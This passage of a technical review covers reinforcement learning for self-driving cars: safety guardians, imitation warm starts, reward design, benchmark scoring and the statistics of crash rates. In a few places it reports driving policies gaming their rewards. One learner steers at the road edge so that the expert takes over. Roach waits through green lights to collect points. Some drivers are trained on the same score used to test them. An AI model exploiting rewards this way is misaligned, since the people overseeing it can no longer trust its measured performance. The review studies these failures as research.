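Here risk is the expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps counting less. The expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$ per step, and $K$ is the size of the range of actions that the switch accepts. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\eta$ is 0.05 and the switch accepts an eighth of all combinations of steering and acceleration ($K = 0.5$), the limit on risk is 7 unsafe steps, compared with 0.1 for the expert driving alone.

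The limit is loose, and its proof assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, which need not hold for a narrow distribution over steering angles. In practice, the learner's safety depends on the guardian's. When Peng and colleagues used experts that reached their destination in only 60% or 30% of tests, training crashes increased.

A good guardian may have crashed many times while it was learning, and the learner's crash count leaves out those crashes. In the main EGPO experiments, the guardian was a PPO policy trained for a long time with batches of 160,000 steps.

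A learner can come to depend on its guardian too. When either team removed the penalty for takeovers, the car learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the expert would then take over and earn a high score. Without the expert it left the road every time. HACO prevents this by charging the learner for the first step of each takeover:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{learner}} \cdot a_{\text{human}}}{\lVert a_{\text{learner}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{human}}\rVert}$$

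Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the learner accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, the penalty is 2. If both accelerate at 0.5 but the learner steers 0.2 to the left and the person 0.2 to the right, the penalty is 0.28. With a fixed penalty of 1, the car learned never to move. People react late, so a fixed penalty can apply to an action that was already correcting the mistake.

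Later work has tried to reduce the person's workload. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) needed about 7,760 human interventions, only 7% fewer than the 8,370 for HACO.

### Blending in a rule-based driver

Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning (SIRL) mixes the expert's action with the learner's instead of switching between them. Han and Yilmaz (2022), in *Learning to Drive Using Sparse Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, took the expert from CARLA's built-in autopilot, which supplied a command about every five metres. If the learner's action has mean $\mu_\pi$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$, and the expert's has $\mu_\psi$ and $\sigma_\psi$, the blended action has the mean

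$$\mu = \frac{\mu_\pi\sigma_\psi^2 + \mu_\psi\sigma_\pi^2}{\sigma_\pi^2 + \sigma_\psi^2}$$

The more certain of the two therefore has more influence. Suppose an untrained network steers 0.4 to the left with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the expert steers straight ahead with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest value Han and Yilmaz tried for the expert. The car then steers only 0.015 to the left.

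They recorded what happened in the first training episode:

| Method | Route completed (%) | Collisions | Time outside the lane (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| SAC with a penalty for leaving the expert's behaviour | 2.4 | 1 | 22.3 |
| Residual RL | 4.9 | 1 | 2.3 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 2 | 32.2 |

SIRL had the most collisions but also drove at least 20 times as far as any other method. It had far fewer collisions per kilometre, though one episode per method is very little data. More importantly, SIRL's networks started with random weights, so the car was mostly following the autopilot in that first episode. The autopilot may have caused the four collisions, but the comparison doesn't include a run with the autopilot alone to check this.

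SIRL is therefore not evidence that starting from imitation reduces crashes. Its expert also stays in the blend after training, whereas a cloned policy has to drive without the expert from the first step of reinforcement learning.

### A shield without imitation

*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) prevented every training crash without training the policy on demonstrations. The car learned to change lanes on a 400-metre, two-lane road in CARLA. Before each action, a safety supervisor predicted where the car and nearby vehicles would be over the next 0.7 seconds. If the car would come too close to another vehicle, it cancelled the lane change or replaced acceleration with braking.

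The unsupervised learner crashed in 129 of 1,500 training drives (8.6%), although another passage of the paper gives its crash rate as 14.5%. The supervised learner never crashed. It also improved faster over the first 200 drives, because collisions didn't cut its practice short. Both learners ended with similar rewards.

However, the test favoured the supervisor. The supervisor predicted other drivers' lane changes with a model of how people weigh risks, and the simulated drivers made their decisions with the same model. The researchers had fitted the model to one person, and it matched 83% of that person's choices. In real traffic the supervisor would sometimes be wrong, and some of its errors could cause crashes.

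Caution can also come from the learning algorithm itself. *RACER* (2024) trained a physical one-tenth-scale car to drive fast between checkpoints. The algorithm discouraged actions when its predictions of their outcomes were uncertain, and the car largely avoided failures during training.

### Restricting the choice to cloned plans: CIMRL

Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, a project at the self-driving company Nuro, combined imitation with a learned shield. An imitation-trained network proposes paths, and reinforcement learning only chooses among them:

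1. The imitation network proposes several paths, and a rule-based planner can add more.
2. A risk critic estimates how much future danger each path carries.
3. The task policy chooses from the paths whose risk is below a threshold.
4. If no path is below it, a recovery policy chooses instead, with the sole aim of reducing risk.

To avoid abrupt changes near the threshold, CIMRL also lowers the value of riskier paths:

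$$Q_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{Q_{\text{task}}}{\exp\big(\tau \lfloor Q_{\text{risk}}/\rho \rfloor\big)}$$

Suppose passing the parked van is worth 10 points with a risk of 0.25, and waiting is worth 8 points with a risk of 0.05. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the value of passing drops to 3.7 points while waiting stays at 8, so the car waits even if both risks are under the threshold.

Booher and colleagues tested trained drivers in Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recorded traffic:

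| Method | Collided (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network's most likely path | 41.3 | 14.2 |
| SAC | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| CIMRL | 16.8 | 21.7 |

CIMRL collided far less than the imitation network but only slightly less than SAC, and it left the road more often than the imitation network. If the published figures set the cloned driver at 100%, CIMRL had 18% fewer collisions and got stuck 45% less often than that driver on 30,000 of Nuro's difficult scenes. With extra paths from the rule-based planner, the reductions were 12% and 83%. Nuro then ran CIMRL policies on public roads.

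These results were measured after training, so they don't show how often the agents crashed while learning. The design should make early training safer, because even a random choice among plausible paths is safer than random steering. The shield offers little protection at first because Booher and colleagues train the risk critic from scratch, and it may rule out the wrong paths until it has learned which situations are dangerous. The recovery policy can also choose only among the proposed paths, so if all of them hit the van, it can only pick the least bad one.

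### Why a clone may not stay safe

A warm start has no guardian, so its safety depends on how well the clone drives and how long that behaviour lasts during reinforcement learning. Some clones drive much better than others. Peng and colleagues cloned their PPO expert from 250,000 steps of driving, and the clone averaged 0.13 crashes per drive in tests. In HACO's experiments, a clone of an hour of human driving averaged 1.00 crashes per drive and almost never reached its destination.

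Part of the better clone's safety came from driving slowly. It averaged 15 km/h, against 28 km/h for the EGPO learner, and finished only 57% of its drives. Reinforcement learning with a reward for progress would push such a clone to drive faster and into situations that its demonstrations don't cover.

Exploration noise and the clone's own errors can also take the car away from the recorded paths. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) improved a cloned driver by training it on an expert's takeovers. A rule-based expert monitored the clone as it drove in CARLA and took over for two seconds if the expert predicted a collision or if their steering differed by more than 0.2. Ordinary PPO after a warm start has no expert to take over at such moments.

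The drop in performance that often follows the switch from imitation to reinforcement learning can also bring crashes back. Suppose a learner starting from random weights crashes in 90% of its first 500 drives and 3% of the next 9,500, for a total of 735 crashes. A clone that crashes in 5% of the first 500 drives and 3% of the rest has 310 crashes. If an untrained critic damages the clone so that it crashes in half of its first 200 drives before returning to those rates, the total rises to 400. Starting from imitation reduces crashes in both cases, but 285 crashes still happen in the last 9,500 drives however the learner starts.

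### Crashes as training data

If a shield prevents every crash during training, the learner may drive badly once the shield is removed. When the shield always stops the car two metres from a van, for example, the critic never receives the collision penalty, so it doesn't learn to rate a fast approach as dangerous.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by storing each blocked action as if it had caused a collision, with the full penalty, so the learner got a warning without an actual crash. But false alarms carry the same penalty as real dangers, so an overcautious supervisor can teach the car to avoid safe gaps in traffic. Human supervisors have a similar influence. HACO's drivers usually slowed the car to rescue it, and the trained agent drove slowly and often gave way at junctions unnecessarily.

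Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, measured how useful crash examples are. They generated about 1,900 short scenes in which another vehicle hits the car, keeping only those where at least one path would have avoided the collision. Imitation can't make good use of these scenes because the recorded path ends in a crash. They instead trained their planner to predict how a simulator would score each path in a fixed set.

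The version of the planner trained with an imitation loss scored 0.266 on 200 new collision scenes, on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers safety, progress and comfort. Removing that loss raised the score to 0.336, and also adding 1,702 collision scenes to the training data raised it to 0.415, so the crash data accounted for about half of the improvement. The score on ordinary driving stayed at 0.83, but it fell to 0.80 when collision scenes made up a larger share of training.

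This planner's score predictions serve much the same purpose as a critic's, although it didn't use reinforcement learning. For a car that will eventually learn on real roads, it makes sense to train the critic on simulated crashes first and to keep a guardian for the real driving.

### What a warm start alone has been shown to do

The closest test comes from the Assetto Corsa benchmark. It used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. When TD-MPC2 had first trained on driving from other tracks, it had far fewer crashes in total while learning a new track. The test used no guardian or shield, so the reduction came from the earlier training. But that training taught the agent both how to drive and how the car responds to its controls, while a cloned policy learns only how to drive. The agent also drove alone on the track.

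*Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) gives related evidence from a real small-scale car, though its policies had first learned to race through reinforcement learning, not imitation. After 10 more minutes of training on the real track, they matched a conventional controller's lap times on average, and after 15 minutes all of them beat it. The fastest was 6.4% quicker, similar to what an earlier project achieved in 84 minutes. Less training time on the track leaves fewer chances to crash, but these results don't measure crashes.

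No published study appears to compare crash counts, from the first reinforcement-learning step, between PPO agents driving in traffic that start from behavioural cloning and otherwise identical agents that don't. IRL-DAL doesn't provide this comparison because every version of it included the cloning phase. It is reasonable to expect a good clone to avoid many of the crashes that a random policy has while learning to stay in its lane. There is no comparable evidence that cloning prevents crashes later in training, and a real car would still need a person or backup system able to take over.

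## How much safer reinforcement learning makes a cloned driver

Adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut failures in difficult simulated traffic by more than half in the two studies that compare fully trained drivers most directly. Many newer results come from the NAVSIM benchmark, where researchers often train on the same score they report, and the effect on collisions there is much less clear.

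### BC-SAC: imitation and reward together

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driver called BC-SAC on more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second scenes. The work came from Waymo, Google and Berkeley. Training maximises a weighted sum of reward and imitation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

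The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective, which SAC handles, and the second is behavioural cloning. The researchers ran eight reinforcement-learning updates for every cloning update throughout training. Because the two methods weren't run in sequence, BC-SAC is evidence for adding a reward to imitation but doesn't test the order of training. Some later papers describe it as fine-tuning a pretrained policy, which doesn't match Lu and colleagues' account.

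The reward consists of two penalties:

$$r = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\, 0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\, -2,\, 0)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance past the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. Passing the parked van with 0.4 metres to spare lowers the reward by 0.6 points at every step, and driving half a metre inside the road edge lowers it by 0.5. Nothing in the reward encourages progress, so only the cloning term trains the car to move. A car standing still at least a metre from everything gets the highest possible reward.

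To sort scenes by difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier on about 86,000 labelled examples. It predicted whether a scene would end in a collision or near miss if an existing planner drove it. They then tested four methods, with three training runs each, while other road users repeated their recorded movements. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that also uses a model of how the car moves. The table shows the percentage of scenes with a collision or road departure when each method trained on the hardest tenth of scenes:

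| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The "all scenes" column comes from a separate set of drives, so its rates can be higher than those for the hardest half.

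The paper's headline result is that BC-SAC had over 38% fewer failures than MGAIL in the hardest scenes. Compared with plain cloning, BC-SAC had 55% fewer failures in those scenes, but the reduction fell to 42% in the hardest tenth of scenes, 35% in the hardest half and 23% over all scenes. MGAIL, which had no reward for safety, failed slightly less often than BC-SAC over all scenes.

BC-SAC also covered only 88% of the expert's distance, compared with 98% for cloning, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. In a separate test, a small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without a major increase in failures, but a large reward made it less safe.

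As in the roundabout tests, replayed cars can hit a slow-moving learner from behind. Lu and colleagues categorized 80 sampled failures, 40 from each method. Being hit by a replayed car accounted for 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's. BC-SAC had fewer side-scrapes (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 times against 8). But seven of its collisions came from encroaching on another lane, while none of MGAIL's did. BC-SAC's reward has no term for keeping to the correct lane.

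The reward helped most where demonstrations were missing. When the methods trained only on the hardest 1% of scenes, cloning's failure rate over all scenes rose from 3.64% to 6.85%, while BC-SAC's rose from 2.81% to 3.38%. However, BC-SAC then covered only 75% of the expert's distance on average, and its results varied widely between runs.

### RAD: imitation first, then reconstructed traffic

*RAD* follows the order this kind of curriculum recommends. Gao and colleagues first trained the perception network to recognise roads and road users. They then froze it and trained the planner to copy human driving. Finally, they alternated PPO and imitation steps in 3,968 reconstructed scenes. The reconstructions use Gaussian splatting, which represents a filmed scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software can redraw from a new position as the car moves.

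Four events carry a penalty and end the drive: hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human's path and turning too far from its direction. The policy chooses steering and speed separately, and each has its own critic. The penalty for hitting a moving road user applies only to the speed choice, while the other three apply to steering. PPO therefore teaches the car to brake or accelerate to avoid a vehicle that cuts in, but doesn't directly teach it to swerve.

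In the comparison of mixing ratios, the driver collided in 22.9% of the 337 test scenes when trained by imitation alone and in 8.9% with the best mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning, a 61% reduction. The threefold reduction claimed in the paper is relative to other imitation-trained drivers, the best of which collided in 27.0% of scenes.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the last stage:

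| Training in the last stage | Collided (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation steps only | 22.9 |
| Full method | 8.9 |
| No penalty for hitting moving road users | 23.8 |
| No extra losses | 24.9 |
| Extra losses but no PPO loss | 18.7 |

The third row suggests that the collision penalty, and not just more practice in the simulator, produced the improvement. The fourth row is more surprising, because PPO without the extra losses did no better than imitation. With the reward alone, PPO only makes the chosen speed less likely after a crash into something ahead. The extra loss moves probability from all faster speeds to all slower ones, so the policy learns which way to correct its mistake. A project that copied RAD's reward but left out these losses might see no benefit.

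The 8.9% probably understates the collision rate a little, because the researchers compared 17 settings on the same 337 scenes and reported the best as their final method. The other good settings collided in 12% to 14% of scenes, which would still be about 40% to 45% fewer collisions than with imitation alone.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The NAVSIM v1 score combines five measurements:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

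$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for keeping a safe time to collision and $C$ for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1, and papers report the total multiplied by 100. $NC$ and $DAC$ are multipliers, so a zero for either makes the total zero.

Passing the parked van safely, with progress of 0.9, scores 95.8, while waiting behind it, with progress of 0.2, scores 66.7. If a crash scores zero, attempting the pass has the higher average score unless more than 30% of attempts end in a crash. A policy trained only to maximise the score would therefore attempt the pass even with a crash risk of nearly 30%, which no passenger would accept.

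The main weakness of NAVSIM results as evidence of safety is that the same score often serves as both the training reward and the test. The test scenes are new, but the policy was trained on the same definition of good driving. If that definition omits something, neither training nor testing will reveal it. NAVSIM v1, for instance, doesn't check for traffic lights or driving direction, and Lian and colleagues found recordings in its data of one driver on the wrong side of the road and another running a light.

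The simulator also carries out each four-second plan without showing the driver what happens, so the score can't measure whether the driver would recover from its own mistakes.

### DriveDPO: a rising score with more collisions

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a driver that chooses among 8,192 fixed paths. In the first stage, the target probability for each path depends on its similarity to the human's path and its NAVSIM score:

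$$p(a) \propto \text{similarity}(a)^{0.1} \times \text{score}(a)$$

Doubling a path's score doubles its target probability, but doubling its similarity to the human raises it by only 7%.

The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse choices and needs no critic. For each scene, the researchers sample 1,024 paths from the policy. The preferred one, $a_w$, has the highest target probability. The rejected one, $a_l$, is the path closest to the human's among those that score below 30. In the van example, the rejected path might follow the human's line almost exactly but clip the van's corner. The loss is

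$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred path becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Choosing rejected paths that look human worked better than choosing the worst path available, with a score of 90.0 against 89.3.

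Shang and colleagues' ablation shows why the total score isn't enough:

| Training | Total | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 |
| NAVSIM score only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| Both, then DPO | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 |

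Training on the score alone raised the total by 4.7 points compared with imitation, but the points lost to collisions almost doubled, from 2.4 to 4.7. The total still rose because the driver progressed further and left the drivable area less often. Including imitation in the training, even with a small weight, prevented much of the increase in collision losses.

The usual comparison for DriveDPO also starts from a policy that had already trained on the benchmark's score. That policy scored 88.8 before the reinforcement stage and 90.0 after it. The policy trained only by imitation scored 82.5, so DPO contributed 1.2 of the 7.5 points gained over imitation alone.

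### Gains for drivers that use language models

Several recent drivers, including *ReCogDrive* (2025), build on models that process both images and text. ReCogDrive's model scored 83.3 after training only on recorded paths. Training on questions and answers about driving scenes added 2.9 points, and a diffusion planner added 0.6, bringing the score to 86.8. Reinforcement learning in the simulator then added 2.8 points, a little less than half of the overall gain.

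AutoVLA, another driver of this kind, has a much larger published gain. Lian and colleagues list it at 80.5 before GRPO and 92.1 afterwards, but the second score is also for the best of six plans. In their own system, taking the best of six raised the score by 3.6 points with one imitation-trained driver and by 2.8 with another. If AutoVLA benefited by a similar amount, reinforcement learning would account for roughly eight of its 11.6 points. A car on the road also couldn't use the benchmark's own score to select a plan, because that score depends on how traffic is about to move.

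Lian and colleagues' tables make it possible to see which parts of the score changed:

| Driver | Total | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 86.8 → 89.6 | 98.3 → 98.2 | 95.1 → 97.8 | 81.1 → 83.5 | 94.3 → 95.2 | 100.0 → 99.8 |
| DriveDPO | 88.8 → 90.0 | 97.9 → 98.5 | 97.3 → 98.1 | 84.0 → 84.3 | 93.6 → 94.8 | 100.0 → 99.9 |
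| Transfuser with GRPO | 84.0 → 87.9 | 97.7 → 98.0 | 92.8 → 94.7 | 79.2 → 88.5 | 92.8 → 96.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| AutoVLA, best of six afterwards | 80.5 → 92.1 | 96.9 → 99.1 | 92.4 → 97.1 | 75.8 → 87.6 | 88.1 → 97.1 | 99.9 → 100.0 |

Reinforcement learning didn't improve ReCogDrive's collision score. Most of the model's gain came from staying on the drivable area, which is a separate safety benefit. Transfuser gained 9.3 points for progress and 0.3 for avoiding collisions. Its progress score of 88.5 is slightly higher than human drivers' 87.5. Comfort was already near 100 for every driver and hardly changed.

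When scores are near 100, a small gain can be a large cut in the points lost to collisions. DriveDPO's rise from 97.9 to 98.5 cut those losses by 29%, and AutoVLA's gain cut them by 71%. With about 12,000 test scenes, DriveDPO's gain is larger than chance variation in the choice of scenes would usually produce, while ReCogDrive's 0.1-point fall is well within that range. AutoVLA improved the most, but best-of-six selection may have removed many of its collisions.

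### Tests that differ from the training reward

A driver that has become safer should also do better on tests it wasn't trained for. NAVSIM v2, which adds checks on traffic rules, partly tests this. ReCogDrive scored 83.6 on it after reinforcement learning, while DiffusionDrive, trained only by imitation, scored 84.3. On NAVSIM v1, ReCogDrive led by 1.5 points.

ReCogDrive's v2 figure may belong to a different version of the model, so that reversal may not mean that it learned to score well on v1 more than it learned to drive well. Its drivable-area score is 97.8 on v1 and 95.2 on v2, close to the 95.1 it had before reinforcement learning. Apart from one older driver, other drivers' drivable-area scores differ by at most about one point between v1 and v2.

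Shang and colleagues tested DriveDPO in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. DriveDPO completed 30.6% of them without a violation, and the best of the four other drivers they tested it against completed 30.0%, a difference of one or two routes. They didn't publish a result without the DPO stage, so the test doesn't show whether that stage helped.

The closed-loop studies of BC-SAC and RAD also base their training rewards on much the same events that they count as failures. Some of their other measurements got worse. BC-SAC covered less distance, as described above. RAD's acceleration and braking became about 14% jerkier and it drove slightly further from the human's path, though its steering became smoother. Similarly, Nuro's CIMRL had fewer collisions but more road departures.

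None of these studies ran an independent test, which would mean training one clone further with reinforcement learning and running it before and after that training in a reactive simulator that neither training stage had used.

### Reading a collision rate

If a driver's true collision rate is $p$ per run, the chance of no collision in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

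$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 1% per run. If each run lasts ten seconds, that is one collision every 17 minutes of similar driving. Showing that a car crashes less than once per million miles would take about three million miles without a crash.

Comparing two drivers takes even more runs. Each driver needs about 10,800 scenes for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 2% to 1.5%. NAVSIM is large enough for that, but 220 or 337 scenes are enough to detect only much bigger differences, such as RAD's fall from 77 collisions to 30. Running both drivers on the same scenes reduces the number needed, because researchers can focus on the scenes where the outcomes differ. More scenes are needed if several come from the same drive, because they are not fully independent.

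BC-SAC's 2.59% applies to the hardest 1% of scenes, and RAD's 8.9% to dense traffic chosen for its collision risk. So the two rates can't be compared with each other, and neither is an estimate of how often the car would crash on an ordinary trip.

### What one training run can show

Networks trained in the same way from different random seeds can drive differently, and testing on more scenes doesn't measure that variation. If each method is trained only once, a large test can show that one particular network is safer than another on those scenes, but not that repeating the training would give the same result.

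The BC-SAC paper ran each method three times. In the hardest scenes, the standard deviation of the failure rate between runs was 0.31 points for BC-SAC and 0.95 for MGAIL. If those figures are typical, MGAIL would come out ahead in about 5% of comparisons using one run of each method, even if BC-SAC were better by the full 1.6 points on average. Over all scenes, where MGAIL led by 0.36 points, the wrong method would come out ahead in about one in five such comparisons.

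Three runs is also a small sample. BC-SAC's advantage over cloning in the hardest scenes is large enough to be convincing, but its advantage over MGAIL, the comparison that produced the 38% figure, could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues give one figure for each version of RAD and don't report how much it varies between seeds. The NAVSIM results for ReCogDrive, DriveDPO and AutoVLA are also given without this variation. A one-point gain on NAVSIM may therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Several research groups found gains after reinforcement learning, which is better evidence than any single figure, although groups are less likely to publish a method that made the score worse.

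### What Waymo and NVIDIA say about their training

Companies with cars on the road have enough driving to measure rare crashes, but they publish little about how each training stage affects crash rates. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the company trains its driver with reinforcement learning in simulation. According to the post, Waymo used to rely heavily on manual driving data and now has far more data from cars driving themselves. When the system finds poor driving in that data, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains on those. Waymo doesn't say in the post whether imitation comes before reinforcement learning.

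Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) doesn't give the order of the training stages either. It calls simulation with reactive traffic essential for reinforcement learning, and describes a separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, that looks for bad driving. The Critic is an evaluator, not the critic network that PPO uses. Waymo uses it because the driver might otherwise end up "grading its own homework", a concern that also applies to NAVSIM. A further system runs on the car, where it checks every planned path and can block dangerous ones.

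Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That result reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps and onboard checks, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

In NVIDIA's 2026 guide to AlpaGym, a tool for training driving models in closed loop, reinforcement learning improves a policy already trained in open loop. The suggested starting reward gives 1 point per unit of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and a small amount for distance from the recorded path. AlpaGym uses GRPO by default. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says that most training recipes for self-driving cars are still open-loop.

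NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion parameters, went through reinforcement learning after its earlier training. On 913 reconstructed scenes, NVIDIA reports closed-loop scores of 1.50 ± 0.13 for this model and 1.37 ± 0.10 for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The ranges overlap, and the models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning. NVIDIA gives no score for Alpamayo 2 Super before reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much that stage changed its driving.

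## Training without an imitation stage, or with the order reversed

Some policies trained with PPO from random weights, with no imitation stage, have scores among the highest on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from logs of real driving. They needed between a hundred million and tens of billions of simulated steps, and they received the positions of other road users from the simulator rather than detecting them in camera images. Other projects train one driving policy by reinforcement learning first, then train a second to imitate it.

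### Reactive and non-reactive simulation

nuPlan runs a driver through 15-second scenes and scores each from 0 to 100 for progress, time to collision, speed limits and comfort. Causing a collision sets the score to zero. The usual test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes, and each runs in two modes. In non-reactive simulation, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In reactive simulation, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other vehicles. IDM is a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians still follow the recording.

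If the learner waits behind a parked van that the human in the log passed immediately, the next car in the log may run into the learner in non-reactive simulation, as happened in the BC-SAC tests. In reactive simulation, that car brakes. But an IDM vehicle won't slow down to let the learner pull out, as a courteous person might.

Reactive traffic can be harder than non-reactive traffic. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested a car that retraces the human's recorded path. It scored 93.5 in non-reactive traffic and 80.3 in reactive traffic, and its collision score fell from 98.8 to 85.6. The path was safe among vehicles that moved as they did when it was recorded, but the car can't adjust when they move differently.

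### One network, four training methods

*DriveMLP*, a Mercedes-Benz project (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), compared four ways of training the same small network: cloning, AIRL (the variant of GAIL with a reusable reward), a mixture of cloning and reinforcement learning modelled on BC-SAC, and PPO from random weights with a reward for staying near the human's path. On nuPlan, AIRL and the mixture also used PPO for their reinforcement learning, and all three PPO-based methods trained for 100 million steps. The researchers ran the same comparison on Highway-Env, a simple motorway simulator, with SAC in place of PPO and three seeds per method.

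| Training method | Highway-Env drives ending in a crash or off the road (%) | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Harder scenes, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 48.7 ± 21.5 | 53.64 | 32.36 | 19.50 |
| AIRL | 9.3 ± 2.9 | 51.74 | 58.74 | 52.09 |
| Cloning mixed with RL | 20.0 ± 17.4 | 77.19 | 78.05 | 65.35 |
| PPO (SAC on Highway-Env), path reward | 7.3 ± 3.6 | 90.38 | 86.51 | 74.50 |

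On Highway-Env, only cloning is clearly worse than the best-performing method. The mixture's results vary so much between seeds that its average is not very informative, and AIRL's rate is too close to the best method's to separate them. The gaps on nuPlan are much larger, but the paper does not report variation between seeds there.

The winning reward explains why PPO could manage without a warm start. With the published settings it is

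$$r_t = 0.7\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_t}{3\kappa_t}\right) + 0.3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\Delta v_t|}{4}\right)$$

where $\delta_t$ is the car's distance from where the human was at that moment, $\kappa_t$ is how far the human moved in that time step and $\Delta v_t$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car that matches the human's speed but lags one step behind earns 0.80. If the human passed the van at 10 m/s and the learner sits behind it, the speed term is worth 0.02 and the position term soon falls to almost nothing. A collision, leaving the road or driving at more than twice the human's speed ends the drive with a penalty of 1.

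PPO therefore gets useful feedback at every step, even when the car drives badly. Training also depends little on distant rewards. The best discount factor was 0.7 at one decision per second, so a reward three seconds away has only about a third of its full weight.

The experiment removes the imitation stage but still relies on demonstrations, because its reward comes from about 270,000 scenes of human driving, or some 1,100 hours. The mixed baseline, BC-SAC, applies cloning and reinforcement learning throughout training, so it doesn't represent a curriculum that clones first and then switches. BC-SAC's reward also consists of safety penalties, so the winning method's 8.5-point lead over it may reflect a better reward more than the absence of a cloning loss. Canevaro and colleagues never started the winning method from a cloned policy, which would show whether a warm start adds anything.

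The 54-point lead over cloning also reflects this network more than imitation in general. Flow Planner, an imitation-trained driver with a more elaborate network, scores 83.3 in reactive traffic, only 3.2 points below DriveMLP. When the researchers applied their method to the encoders of three established imitation planners, it beat the original planners by 1.3 to 5.3 points.

Adding the car's own speed, acceleration and steering to the network's inputs slightly lowered the clone's non-reactive score, from 54.9 to 53.6, but raised the PPO policy's from 78.8 to 90.4. This is relevant to the copycat problem because, in closed loop, a policy that merely continues the current motion soon leaves the human's path and loses reward.

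### PPO without human driving to copy

CaRL takes its reward from rules instead of recordings:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ drops below 1 when the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts a penalty of $T = 1$.

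Suppose the van stands halfway along the route. The car ends with 49 points if it hits the van, 50 if it waits behind it forever, and up to 100 if it passes safely. Ignoring discounting, trying to pass beats never passing whenever the chance of success exceeds 2%, so CaRL's reward can favour a risky pass. CIRL's reward had the opposite fault and made passing a loss. CaRL's reward works as long as the car can find a safer moment to pass, because waiting for one barely lowers its score.

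Earlier PPO drivers used more detailed rewards. Roach, from 2021, earned points at every step for matching a target speed set by hand-written rules, and the target was zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that it sometimes learned to wait through green lights to collect more of these points at the next red. The simpler reward avoids such loopholes but gives PPO less guidance. With small training batches, PPO scored 21 in CARLA using the simpler reward and 34 using Roach's. With batches four times as large, it scored 38 using the simpler reward and 2 using Roach's.

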